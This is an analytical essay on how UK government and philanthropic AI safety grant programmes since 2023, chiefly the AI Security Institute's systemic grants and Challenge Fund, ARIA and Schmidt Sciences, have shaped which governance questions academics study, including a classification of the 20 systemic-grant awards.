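# How government and philanthropic AI safety grants since 2023 have shaped academic research on AI governance

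## How can a research call steer what academics study?

AI governance covers the laws, institutions, company rules and informal habits by which people decide how to build and use artificial intelligence. Academics in law, political science, economics, philosophy, sociology and computer science study it, and they ask different kinds of questions. Can an outsider test whether a model would help someone carry out a cyber-attack? Should a private company be free to decide alone when to release such a model? If software takes over half the work of a profession, who keeps the savings? Experiments can largely answer the first question. The other two also need evidence, but people who agree on every fact can still disagree about the answer because their interests conflict.

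New funding for this research followed the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The government set up an AI Safety Institute in the run-up. At the next summit, in Seoul, the digital secretary announced a grant programme for outside researchers, directed by the Institute, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. In *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), a notice of the coming programme, the Institute invited proposals from researchers in any field and promised to work with other countries' safety institutes.

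Trade unions, human rights organisations and the government's former AI advisory council signed an open letter complaining that the summit marginalised the workers most affected by AI while a "select few corporations" shaped the rules, as reported in the British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI*. The letter was about who was invited to the summit, not research grants, but a similar complaint leads to the hypothesis that safety funders have drawn academics towards measurement and engineering and away from questions of power and money. If funders did that, they did it largely through calls, which are published invitations to apply that set out the scope, rules and criteria.

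### The three main funders

The AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests advanced AI models, informs policymakers about the risks, and gives grants to outside researchers.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a public body that the UK Parliament created to pursue long-term scientific breakthroughs, with a high degree of independence in how it awards funding. Its Safeguarded AI programme began as an attempt to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now concentrates on tools for checking that software is correct and on their use in cybersecurity.

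Schmidt Sciences is a nonprofit that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy founded in 2024. Its AI Safety Science programme funds technical methods for testing and evaluating large language models, according to *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025).

### Where a funder can shape the research

A research call's scope text starts to filter topics before anyone applies. The AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) wanted work on "systemic AI safety", its name for protecting the institutions and infrastructure in which people deploy AI, rather than making the models themselves safer. *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, the post that opened the call, included misinformation, critical infrastructure and "labour market transformation" among its example topics. The last of these could attract economists,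 but the institute also promised to prioritise "concrete, actionable approaches", and a study of which occupations will lose income does not obviously offer one.

Schmidt Sciences drew its boundary differently in its 2026 call, which says in its opening sentence that the programme "supports technical research". Within that limit, the call is flexible. Its list of questions is only guidance, and a proposal need not match any of them word for word if it clearly advances the scientific aim of the relevant section. Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, a notice to the university's own researchers, repeats the opening sentence almost verbatim and lists the call under AI and machine learning, where few political scientists seeking funding are likely to look.

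ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call (2024) invited economists, lawyers and political scientists to study political and distributive questions about a single technology. Its example problems ranged from legitimate public control of AI to how to see the benefits of automation "justly redistributed". ARIA would judge each project by its ability to shape the design and deployment of Safeguarded AI systems, and it left studies of those systems' social impact for a later call. A scholar of inequality could apply, but only to study inequality as it related to Safeguarded AI.

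A funder can also change a call's scope while the call is running. The AI Security Institute published an updated list of priority areas, "aligned more closely with the AISI Research Agenda", and encouraged applicants to read it before applying.

Eligibility rules determine who can apply. According to the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a set of answers for applicants, a project's lead needed a UK employer that could receive public research money. Businesses and civil society groups qualified, but unattached scholars did not, and at most 30 per cent of a grant could go to partners abroad. The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, also admitted academic institutions and non-profits from other countries. Such rules can also draw researchers in, as when ARIA asked specifically for teams with strong expertise in the economic, social, legal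 and political sciences.

Academic reviewers have preferences of their own, so giving them the judgement does not make it neutral. For the systemic grants, people outside the AI Safety Institute and the government's research council did the first assessment. The Institute reserved the right to pick part of the shortlist by lot, which would reduce the influence of everyone's preferences, including the funder's. Gläser and Laudel (2016), in *Governing Science*, a review of research on how science policy affects the content of science, conclude that peer selection, together with researchers' efforts to anticipate it, moves work towards mainstream, low-risk and applied topics.

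Outside reviewers and an expert panel cut more than 300 applications for the systemic grants to 82 and assessed those, but the AI Security Institute made the final choice of 20 itself, according to its *Strengthening AI resilience*. The announcement doesn't include a ranking by the panel, so readers cannot tell whether the Institute departed from one. ARIA concentrates the decision further. Under its review procedure, expert reviewers score proposals but cannot advance or reject them. A Programme Director recommends a portfolio, defends it at an internal meeting and may change it there, and the chief executive approves the result. Programme Directors also define the research area and build the programme, according to ARIA's *How we work*, so the person who wrote the theory behind the call also assesses the proposals against it.

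Help with the proposal is the stage that leaves the least public record. Applicants whom the AI Security Institute shortlists for the Challenge Fund work with one of its "Research Sponsors" to revise the full application, typically for four to six weeks. At ARIA, the Programme Director and the winning applicant negotiate activities, milestones and budget after selection. These discussions may only tidy a budget, but they may also turn a study of who should control a system into a study of how to monitor it, and the public would see only the revised version.

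Administrative terms such as grant size and payment schedule favour some kinds of work. The Challenge Fund offered between £50,000 and £200,000 per project and normally paid at the end, once the Institute had approved a final evaluation report. A large university can carry the cost for a year, but a small charity that studies the effects of AI on benefit claimants may not be able to. Schmidt Sciences offered up to $1 million in one tier and from $1 million to more than $5 million in another, and said it was most interested in ambitious proposals for the larger tier. Grants of that size suit teams that need engineers and computing power better than a pair of legal theorists, who would struggle to spend the money.

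Renewal is a funder's last opportunity to steer research, and its influence may be strong then because researchers have staff whose contracts are running out. The AI Safety Institute expected results from its first phase of systemic grants to guide a second phase of larger ones. Changes in a funder's priorities also take effect at renewal. In its 2026 redirection towards cybersecurity, ARIA let first-phase teams working on applications in other sectors finish their projects, but it dropped the planned second-phase call and considered extending only a small number of those projects.

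### Steering, selection, relabelling and displacement

A funder may make many awards for evaluation, which measures what an AI system can do, tends to do or puts at risk. The list of awards alone is not enough to tell how this came about.

Steering is a change in what researchers study that would not have happened without the funder. Imagine a legal scholar who plans a book on who should have the power to license AI models, reads a call, and spends the next two years designing tests for courtroom chatbots instead. With selection, nobody moves. An invented computing laboratory has been building such tests since 2021; it applies, wins, and carries on. (Selection can become steering later, if the laboratory uses the money to take on doctoral students who would otherwise have studied something else.)

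A call can lead academics to relabel their work without changing it. For example, a sociologist halfway through a study of rota software in hospitals might write "systemic AI safety" on the form, get the grant and finish the study she would have finished anyway. A call can also displace research, when new money for one kind of question reduces the work done on another. If a department can afford one new post and a grant will cover half the salary of an evaluation researcher, it may hire one instead of the economist it had wanted for a project on market power in cloud computing. Less research on market power then gets done, even though no individual has changed topic.

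Earlier studies of science funding suggest that several of these processes run at once. Gläser and Laudel find that relabelling, which they call "window dressing", plays an important part in how researchers win money, but that funders' priorities still have an effect. They also report that grants can hinder changes of topic because reviewers favour proposals that build on an applicant's previous work, which points to selection. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) argues that permanently redirecting scientists may also cost more than policymakers expect. Most of the studies that Gläser and Laudel found on changes of topic rely on interviews in which researchers described their own behaviour, and the two conclude overall that scholars know little about how governance affects research content.

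The AI Security Institute required proposals to its Challenge Fund to offer research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Every applicant has a reason to promise this, and the promise is hard to check. Even when the promise is true, the grant may not steer what a laboratory studies, because the laboratory may use the money to do more of what it already does.

Tracing an effect to one funder is harder still. *Why Funding?*, the introduction to a journal's special issue on research funding, argues that researchers adapt to the whole range of funders, and that each funder's terms make the others more or less attractive. The safety funders also overlap. Schmidt Sciences has joined the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the AI Security Institute, and one member of the project's advisory board, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is also a Schmidt grantee. If a researcher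 moves into evaluation after reading two or three similar calls, the change can't be attributed to a single funder.

### Sorting projects by their main question

Counting the kinds of projects funders chose requires sorting every funder's projects by the same rule. The rule below puts each project in one class based on its main question.

| Class | What the main question asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
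| Evaluation and measurement | What can an AI system do, what does it tend to do, or what does it put at risk? | An AI Security Institute award to evaluate how groups of AI agents cooperate |
| Technical methods | Can someone build a safeguard, or prove something about an AI system? | An AI Security Institute award for a way to run AI models confidentially |
| Safety of organisations and sectors | How can a hospital, court, employer or industry use AI without serious failures? | An AI Security Institute award for processes to investigate and learn from AI incidents |
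| Political | Who decides over AI, by what right, and how do people settle conflicts of interest? | ARIA's question about how to govern Safeguarded AI legitimately |
| Distributive | Who gains and who loses from AI, for example in income, work or market power? | ARIA's question about sharing the benefits of automation justly |

The rule can be applied by reading the title and any summary published by the funder or the university, then asking what result would count as success. Subject matter does not determine the class. For example, a project that measures whether hiring software rejects older applicants belongs under evaluation, even though its findings matter to people who care about distribution, while a project on whether those applicants should have a veto over the software is political. If a project addresses two questions, the one that the rest of the work serves determines its class,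 and the other is mentioned but not counted.

Sociotechnical research studies a technology together with the people and organisations that use it. It has no class of its own because it is a way of working that researchers can apply to any of the five questions.

One of the systemic grants is a good test of the rule. The AI Security Institute awarded it to Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London for "Work for AI Safety", whose subtitle includes "sociotechnical capabilities in the workplace to counter systemic risks". In its announcement, the institute also describes "developing AI risk training for union workers", which is almost certainly the same project. Going by that wording, the project belongs under the safety of organisations and sectors, because it would succeed if workers became better at spotting and handling AI failures.

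The project stays under the safety of organisations and sectors, with a political second question, though more detail makes that choice less certain. According to the Digital Environment Research Institute's *Claudine Tinsman*, a staff profile of a researcher on the project, the team works with union leaders through the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, to develop ways of monitoring AI risks at work. There is a fair case for calling this political, because whether employees can monitor their employer's AI is partly a question of authority. There is a weaker case for calling it distributive, because a risk at work can be a risk to someone's pay. The project stays where it is because the profile describes helping workers identify and respond to risks and writing guidance for them, and mentions no inquiry into what power workers ought to have or who profits.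 A published paper on bargaining rights would be a good reason to reclassify it.

Before Neff won the grant, she had agreed to co-chair a TUC taskforce to draft legislation on AI and workers' rights, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, which she then directed. Drafting labour law is political work, and the grant's title gives no hint of it. Her role suggests selection, since the Institute picked someone already working on AI and employment. But it also fits relabelling, if she would have trained union members anyway, or steering, if the call turned her from legislation towards risk monitoring.

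Titles and short summaries are not enough to tell which of these happened. That would take the first draft of the proposal, the applicant's other plans and grants at the time, and some account of how the team divided its hours. Titles also leave out people who read the scope text and never applied. Sorting projects by title probably undercounts work on political and distributive questions too, because applicants have good reason to use the funder's terms, which in these calls were mostly about risk and safety.

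## What did the UK's Systemic AI Safety Grants ask for and fund?

The Systemic AI Safety Grants were the Institute's first grants, and it designed them for research on society's ability to cope with AI. If any government safety funder paid academics to study power or income, one would expect to find that research among these grants.

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, announced the programme at the Seoul summit on 22 May 2024, with up to £8.5 million in funding. She argued in the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* that the Institute already had ways to evaluate AI models, so the next step was "making AI safe across the whole of society". One example of a suitable proposal was curbing fake images by intervening on the platforms that spread them rather than the models that generate them. Shahar Avin, a researcher at the Centre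 for the Study of Existential Risk, would lead the programme with the Institute's research director, Christopher Summerfield. The government expected to turn the most promising proposals into longer projects, possibly with more funding.

Labour won the general election that July, and the call opened on 15 October under a new technology secretary, Peter Kyle. The first phase offered £4 million for about 20 projects, with up to £200,000 for each, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. The remaining £4.5 million of the £8.5 million would follow "in due course" with further phases.

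Kyle's reason for the grants differed slightly from Donelan's. "My focus is on speeding up the adoption of AI across the country," he said, and he presented the research as a way to earn the public trust that adoption needs. A project on how a hospital can use a diagnostic tool safely fits that purpose better than one on whether patients should be able to refuse the tool. Ministers' remarks don't bind reviewers, though, and the documents applicants worked from were broader than Kyle's remarks.

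### What applicants could propose

The call mainly distinguished between work on AI models and work on everything around them. The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* illustrates this with misinformation. Research on how to build users' trust in legitimate digital content, even while AI outputs remain unreliable, was in scope, but further training to make a model's answers more factual was not. This rule excluded much ordinary machine learning research and appeared to favour social scientists.

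The grants focused on the next two to five years, when the Institute expected firms in more sectors to adopt AI, models to act on users' behalf, and models to interact with each other more often. It was less interested in highly advanced capabilities that might take much longer to arrive. This excluded speculation about superintelligence, but it also disadvantaged researchers who study slow changes, such as how AI might shift the share of national income that goes to wages.

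The AI Safety Institute told applicants that the programme aimed to create "technical methods, tools and knowledge" that would help the Institute and its partners protect societal systems. If "technical" applies to all three nouns, a study of labour law hardly qualifies, but if it applies only to "methods", almost any useful finding does. The wider reading looks right because elsewhere in the document the Institute described the scope as "deliberately broad", promised to fund sociotechnical research, and counted new regulations among the interventions it wanted to understand. Successful proposals would be innovative, relevant, feasible and actionable. Under either reading, the research had to be useful to a government body that manages risk, which is a narrower test than whether it would tell the public something important.

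The example topics, which cover ten sectors and five society-wide problems, include political and distributive subjects. One question is how market structure affects the systemic risks of advanced AI, and another is how existing power dynamics shape people's reliance on AI. In the entry on food, water and energy, the concern is that AI could encourage further centralisation of production and control. In the labour market entry, the Institute asked which interventions would lead firms to use AI alongside workers instead of replacing them, making workers across the income range more valuable.

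That labour question is distributive by any definition, while the others are closer to questions about risk with a political cause. Suppose an economist wanted to study the few companies that sell access to the most capable models. If she asked whether a failure at one of them would disable banks and hospitals at the same time, her proposal would match the example about market structure. If she asked whether the same companies charge too much or have too much influence over ministers, she would have to explain what systemic risk her answer reduced. She could still have applied, because the Institute described its list as a starting point and encouraged applications on other problems.

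Applicants also had one worked problem statement to imitate. Its main question was how to classify and monitor people's reliance on AI models, using legal and medical advice as the case. Public bodies lacked figures on how much people use AI for such advice, standard metrics for deciding when reliance is appropriate, and scenarios for how heavy use would affect the two sectors. A good answer would consist largely of indicators and forecasts. The example is a better guide to the Institute's preferences than the long list of topics because it shows what a finished proposal should look like.

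The Institute openly wanted to change what researchers work on. One of its initial goals, in the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants*, was to "found a new field of research focused on this problem". In the same passage, it hoped to fund groups it knew little about or had underestimated. Founding a field would steer research if it worked, while finding groups that already do the work is a form of selection.

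The timetable gave teams that already had a researcher and a partly developed study a large advantage over scholars who hoped to enter the subject. The Institute planned to decide by mid-January 2025 and wanted winners ready to start on 5 February, about three weeks later, but universities can rarely advertise and fill a post that quickly. Winners then had 12 months, with no extensions outside exceptional circumstances. Fieldwork that depends on slow negotiations, for example with an employer who has to let the researchers in, would also have been hard to fit into the year.

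Grantees also had to report progress every quarter against agreed performance metrics, attend regular meetings with the AI Safety Institute, and present work in progress to each other. The Institute's project officers could suspend a grant if the metrics arrived late or fell below an acceptable standard. The Institute said that in return grantees would get computing resources if they needed them and access to experts in AI and specific sectors.

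### From 300 applications to 20 awards

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, which supports business innovation, ran the competition. Both belong to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for public research money. UKRI also includes the Economic and Social Research Council, but the Institute didn't name it as a partner. Economists and lawyers could still apply, but the omission may have affected who heard about the call and who volunteered to review.

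UKRI recruited reviewers through an open survey addressed to researchers, industry and the charitable sector, among others. According to UKRI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024), each would spend about three hours reviewing between 28 November and 5 December. More than 150 people took part. If they kept to that estimate, each of the roughly 300 applications received about an hour and a half of review in total, divided among its readers. Such quick reading probably helps proposals whose use is obvious from the summary, though nobody can check this without the scores.

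Roughly a quarter of the applications reached the shortlist of 82, and fewer than 7 per cent of applicants won a grant. The award announcement does not state whether any applications were shortlisted by lottery. Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, chaired the panel that judged the shortlisted applications on merit and potential impact. The Institute had said it would base its final choice on the panel's recommendations and the programme's objectives.

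The AI Security Institute announced the total number of applications but gave no breakdown by subject. This is the most serious gap in the evidence on the programme, because we can't infer the Institute's view of a subject from the funded projects without knowing how many proposals on it were rejected. For example, the lack of a funded study of market power could mean that the Institute rejected many such proposals or that it received none.

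The AI Security Institute published the results on 3 April 2025, seven weeks after it dropped "Safety" from its name. The name change is unlikely to explain which projects it chose, because the published timetable scheduled those decisions for January, before the change.

### Sorting the 20 awards

The table applies the five-class rule to the titles and short descriptions in the announcement. The last column gives the class a reasonable person might choose instead, or a dash where the choice was easy.

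| Project leads and organisations | Project (shortened title) | Class | Nearest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babuta, Janjeva and Stockwell, Alan Turing Institute | AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents | Organisations and sectors | Evaluation |
| Serb and Prodromakis, Edinburgh | AEGIS, an AI-enabled guide for investment strategies | Organisations and sectors | Technical |
| Sheil, Schooling and Ganesh, Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin | Safety of AI systems in the public sector | Organisations and sectors | Political |
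| Bentley, Meadow and Wavell, King's College London, Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics | Workforce development for safe cyber-physical systems | Organisations and sectors | Distributive |
| Macrae, Nottingham | Learning from systemic AI safety incidents | Organisations and sectors | – |
| Liza, Ahmed and Deane, East Anglia and Sussex | BRA(AI)N, on resilience and accountability | Organisations and sectors | Political |
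| Neff, Queen Mary | Work for AI Safety | Organisations and sectors | Political |
| Shuaib, Newtons Tree | CLIO, on oversight of language models in clinics | Organisations and sectors | – |
| Keers, Liu and McCarroll, Ulster | Agentic AI in judicial decision-making | Organisations and sectors | Political |
| Thomson and Waine, Health and Safety Executive and Emlyn Square | SAFEHAZ, on AI in high-hazard environments | Organisations and sectors | – |
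| Bibi, Torr and Mahdi, Oxford | Safety of AI agents that operate computers | Evaluation | Technical |
| Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, Edinburgh | AI agents in competitive and cooperative games | Evaluation | Technical |
| McGill, Jones and Guha, Glasgow and Edinburgh | WearAI, on vulnerabilities from smart wearables | Evaluation | Technical |
| Lu, Palade and Davis, Coventry | Risk of synthetic data in autonomous vehicles | Evaluation | Organisations and sectors |
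| Ehsan, Stilgoe and Milford, Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology | PRIV-LOC, on working out where photographs were taken | Evaluation | Technical |
| Zaidi, Nizami and Hafeez, Leeds | Cooperation among AI agents in telecoms | Evaluation | Organisations and sectors |
| Du, King's College London | Cooperative behaviour of generative agents | Evaluation | – |
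| Kogias and Haddadi, Imperial College London | C3Infer, for running AI models confidentially | Technical | – |
| Bronstein, Rabbany and Huang, Oxford, McGill and Mila | AI agents for checking information | Technical | – |
| Hawes and Chang, Oxford | AI and hard choices | Technical | – |

Ten projects are on the safety of organisations and sectors, seven are on evaluation, and three are on technical methods. No project's main question is political or distributive.

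Several of these projects could fit another category. PRIV-LOC proposes both to assess and to mitigate privacy risks, and Edinburgh's study of games aims both to understand agents' behaviour and to improve it. Classifying either as technical would leave the combined total for evaluation and technical work at ten. The Turing project concerns how people could exploit synthetic content to worsen unrest, which is partly a measurement question. AEGIS is the hardest to place, because its title describes a tool for investors, while the announcement mentions finance only among the sectors whose risks the projects will map. Moving the Turing project and AEGIS into evaluation or technical work would raise the total to 12 of the 20, while moving the Coventry and Leeds projects out instead would lower it to eight.

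On a generous reading, four of the projects could count as political. The Ulster team might be asking whether a machine should have any part in judging a case, and the East Anglia project has "accountability" in its title. Neff's work with unions and the Cambridge guidance for public bodies both touch on who gets a say over AI at work and in government. Political projects would still be a fifth of the awards, and whether these four belong in that group depends on what the teams did with the money.

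The distributive class is empty or nearly so. The Institute grouped three projects under the heading of protecting workers in AI-driven industries, but their descriptions are about the effect of automation on operators' skills, risk training for union members, and the risks of adopting AI in local government decisions. The King's College project has "distributive" as its alternative class because losing a skill can cost a worker money, but its title presents the aim as a workforce able to build safe systems.

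Six of the 20 titles mention AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with limited supervision. The Institute had listed agents among its example topics, with questions about collusion and how agents interact. It had also invited proposals on market structure, the labour market and democratic processes, but none of the titles mentions markets, wages, ownership, inequality or democracy.

These figures support only half of the hypothesis. About half of the awards went to people studying how a clinic, court, regulator or public body can use AI without serious failures, so the Institute funded more than evaluation and engineering. But no award had as its main question who should make decisions about AI or who profits from it, although the programme had named several such questions as suitable.

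Universities lead 17 of the 20 projects. The other three leads are the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI), the company Newtons Tree, and the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive (the workplace safety regulator). No trade union or campaign group is among the named awardees, although civil society had been invited to apply.

### Four projects in detail

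Carl Macrae's project at Nottingham is the clearest case of safety research on institutions. Macrae set out to develop processes for investigating and learning from AI incidents, similar to those used in aviation. When an aircraft crashes, or nearly does, investigators who have no role in assigning blame work out what happened, and other airlines change their procedures as a result. The project closely matches one of the Institute's example questions, about how information gets from the people who spot a risk to the people who can do something about it. Investigators also need the power to make a company hand over its records, and somebody has to grant it. A project that concentrated on that power would belong in the political class, but Macrae's, judging by its title, concentrates on the process.

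Gina Neff's Work for AI Safety, the project with union leaders, has a similar aim but relies on employees to notice the failures. Its postdoctoral researcher, Claudine Tinsman, joined after a doctorate in cyber security at Oxford, according to the Digital Environment Research Institute. This is weak evidence that the grant steered research. Even if Neff would have done the same work without it, a researcher trained in security is now studying workplaces. But this is only one person's first job after a doctorate, and she might have made the same move with other funding.

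The project is also quite different from the Institute's own labour-market example, which labour economists would have answered with evidence on wages and tasks, and advice on how to make firms keep their staff. Neff's team helps existing staff handle the risks of new software.

Nick Hawes, a roboticist, and Ruth Chang, a philosopher, won their grant for "AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model". Chang is known for arguing that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. For example, a town with one empty building might have to choose between a library and a clinic, and after long thought neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly larger reading room should make the library the better choice, but usually the choice stays as hard as before.

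Parity is a problem for any machine that gives each option a single score and takes the highest. Two scores are either equal or one is higher, so the machine cannot represent parity. It will pick an option that scores a hundredth of a point higher even when the two are on a par. A system that could recognise parity might stop and hand the decision to a person. The Institute describes the project's aim as "fundamental improvements to AI decision theory" that would lead AI systems to make safer choices, but its announcement does not make clear how far the project got with parity.

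The award does not fit neatly within the call. The Institute had excluded interventions on AI models themselves, and a better way for a machine to choose is very close to one. Hawes and Chang could fairly reply that a theory of choice is not a model, and that it would govern how a whole system behaves once a hospital or council is using it. Even so, the Institute was willing to interpret its boundary loosely for an unusual technical idea, but it made no award on market structure, one of the questions it had listed. It is unknown whether it received a good proposal on that question.

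PRIV-LOC is the best example of a mixed team. Vision-language models, which process images and text, can sometimes work out where a photograph was taken from road signs, plants or buildings. This can help a journalist check a video, but it can also help a man find a former partner who has moved away from him. Shoaib Ehsan's team at Southampton works with Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, and Michael Milford of Queensland University of Technology. They planned to assess the risk and develop ways to prevent it. The project is classed as evaluation because prevention depends on knowing how well the models can locate photographs. As Stilgoe's involvement illustrates, the class shows little about who did the work or whether they also wrote about who should control such models.

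### What have the projects published?

The Institute has released much less about the results than about the awards. Around June 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Grants* described the 20 projects as "currently in the delivery period" and listed no papers, tools or datasets from them. The awards announcement had promised insights over the following 12 months, so the work should have finished by about April 2026.

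The lack of a list of outputs is poor evidence that the grantees have produced nothing. They own what they produce, and the grant terms require them to make every reasonable effort to share it with the public and release any software under an open-source licence. Researchers normally meet this duty by publishing in journals and at conferences under their own names, so compiling a full record would mean following all 20 teams and checking acknowledgements for the grant. Papers in law and the social sciences also often take more than a year to appear, so an early count would overrepresent computer science and make the portfolio look more technical than it is.

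The teams sent quarterly updates and end-of-grant reports to the Institute and UKRI. These would settle most of the doubtful cases in the table, but the call documents include no plan to publish them.

### Did the second phase open?

In its first notice, the AI Safety Institute promised a second phase, in which it would invite bids for "more substantial proposals" after the initial grants. UKRI also told potential reviewers to expect future rounds with larger awards. One of the Institute's main tests of the first phase's success was whether it identified promising directions for larger grants.

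The public evidence suggests that the second phase never opened as a separate call. The next-steps section of the April 2025 announcement covers only the 20 projects. On its mid-2025 grants page, the AI Security Institute described the programme's objectives in the past tense and offered prospective applicants its new Challenge Fund instead. In August 2025, the Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) still referred to the scheme as the "Systemic Safety Phase 1 programme".

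By February 2026 the Institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend, had £27 million, 60 projects and a second round due that summer, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In October the government promised the Institute another £120 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the wider package to cyber and biological threats and doesn't mention systemic grants, but the omission is weak evidence because a news story about a budget would probably leave out a small grant round anyway.

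The Institute may have folded systemic work into the Challenge Fund, whose description includes AI failures in financial markets, healthcare and energy grids, or it may have paid for follow-up projects without an open competition. Neither possibility publicly accounts for the roughly £4.5 million left from the original £8.5 million.

The missing round probably mattered more to researchers studying institutions than to computer scientists. A computer scientist with a year of results on AI agents could take them to the Alignment Project or another technical fund. The August 2025 document includes a question about whether unsuccessful applicants to the systemic grants could reuse their proposals there. A scholar who had spent the year studying unions or public bodies would have found it harder to rewrite that work as research on controlling model behaviour.

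## What did the AI Security Institute fund after its change of name?

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute on 14 February 2025, in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The Institute has since opened two more funds, the Challenge Fund, for a range of safety and security research, and the much larger Alignment Project. If the Institute also narrowed its idea of what academics should study, the terms and awards of those two funds should show it.

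### What the new name left out

UK ministers announced the new name in the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and linked the name to serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. They gave the Institute a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. They wrote that the Institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

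In the same release, Kyle promised that the Institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been its focus from the start. The Institute could keep that promise while excluding bias only if it had never done much work on bias, which is roughly what Hogarth implied.

Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, said that the staff were scientists and "not politicians", so they were not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination. That is a political question because answering it means settling a conflict between groups of people, and there is a respectable argument that government scientists have no authority to do so. The argument is weaker for outside academics, because a law professor with a grant decides nothing on the government's behalf, and arguing about what counts as discrimination is part of her job.

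Researchers can also evaluate models for bias, for example by sending a model a thousand CVs that are identical except that half have foreign names, and comparing the scores. Ministers therefore took a measurable topic away from the Institute along with the political one, so the change wasn't simply a shift from politics to measurement.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, citing its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports "socio-technical solutions to bias and discrimination". A researcher on bias could therefore still seek funding from the same department, but through a scheme that funds people to build solutions.

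The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was "deeply concerned". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) focused on the partnership with the defence laboratory, which it took as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on the weaknesses of current AI governance, argues that the renaming took civil society's concerns out of scope and gave affected people less chance to contest decisions.

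After the renaming, the Institute announced an award for work with trade unionists and opened its next fund to non-profit organisations in any country. The government's listing for that fund does not repeat the February release's exclusion of bias. Still, a researcher who had read the release would have had good reason not to submit a proposal on bias in March, and no record would show that decision.

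### The Challenge Fund

The Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after the speech in Munich, and offered £5 million in grants of £50,000 to £200,000. In the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, ministers argued, much as Kyle had for the systemic grants, that safer AI would earn public trust, which would speed up adoption and so bring growth.

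According to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund*, the Institute's guide for applicants set out four priorities: safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Safeguards stop people from misusing a model, for example to plan an attack. Control arrangements limit the damage an AI system can do if it behaves badly. Alignment means making a system's goals and actions match what people intend. Societal resilience concerns the systems and infrastructure that AI could disrupt.

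Work on the models themselves, which had been out of scope under the systemic grants, now accounted for three of the four priorities. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund*, a page in a database of research funding, lists the scheme under science, technology, engineering and physical sciences, so a sociologist searching by subject would probably have missed it. The Institute also welcomed innovative topics outside the four priorities, provided they concerned the safe and secure development of AI.

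Applicants began with a short expression of interest, and those on the shortlist then revised the full proposal with a Research Sponsor from the Institute's staff. According to the UK government's official listing, *AISI Challenge Fund*, the time this revision took depended on the proposal. By June 2025 the AI Security Institute's grants page gave two weeks as typical, and the Institute later allowed four weeks in the Alignment Project.

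In two weeks a sponsor can correct a budget and sharpen a question, but a longer exchange gives the sponsor time to steer the research by changing the question. The help especially benefits outsiders. A criminologist who has never written for a security agency gains more from a sponsor than a computer scientist who already knows the staff, and she might not win a grant without one.

The Institute normally paid at the end of a project, though it would consider part payments along the way. This seemed hard on small organisations. After three months, in response to complaints, the Institute announced monthly payments in arrears in *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*, mainly to ease the strain on smaller organisations. A charity would still have to cover the first month's wages itself, but no longer a year's.

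The fund had received more than a hundred applications by then. If the Institute spent the full £5 million, it made at least 25 awards, and possibly many more if they were small.

### What did the resilience strand pay for?

Social scientists had their best chance of funding in the societal resilience strand. The Institute's societal resilience team monitors how people use advanced AI and reports the risks to government. In the Institute's *Navigating the uncharted*, the team named four areas it was working on and funding through the Challenge Fund.

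| Area | What worries the Institute |
|---|---|
| Critical overreliance | Operators of energy grids, supply chains or telecoms networks depend on AI so heavily that its errors cause accidents or wide failures |
| Emotional dependence | People, especially the young and vulnerable, become attached to AI companions and open to manipulation |
| Fraud and crime | Criminals use AI to run more convincing scams on a larger scale |
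| Financial instability | AI agents react to one another in financial markets and set off a crash |

The team chose areas where current or near-term AI could cause serious harm and where it believed it could feasibly track and reduce that harm. The second criterion probably does more to keep political questions out than anything ministers said in Munich. For example, researchers can count how many teenagers talk to an AI companion for three hours a day, but tracking can't settle whether a company should be allowed to sell companionship to teenagers.

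The team was interested in some distributive questions. It wanted to know which groups are most at risk from AI and what makes them vulnerable, but it had much less interest in who gains. It listed the labour market only as a further subject to monitor, along with education, healthcare and justice. This was less ambitious than the systemic call a few months earlier, in which the Institute had asked how to get firms to use AI alongside workers instead of replacing them.

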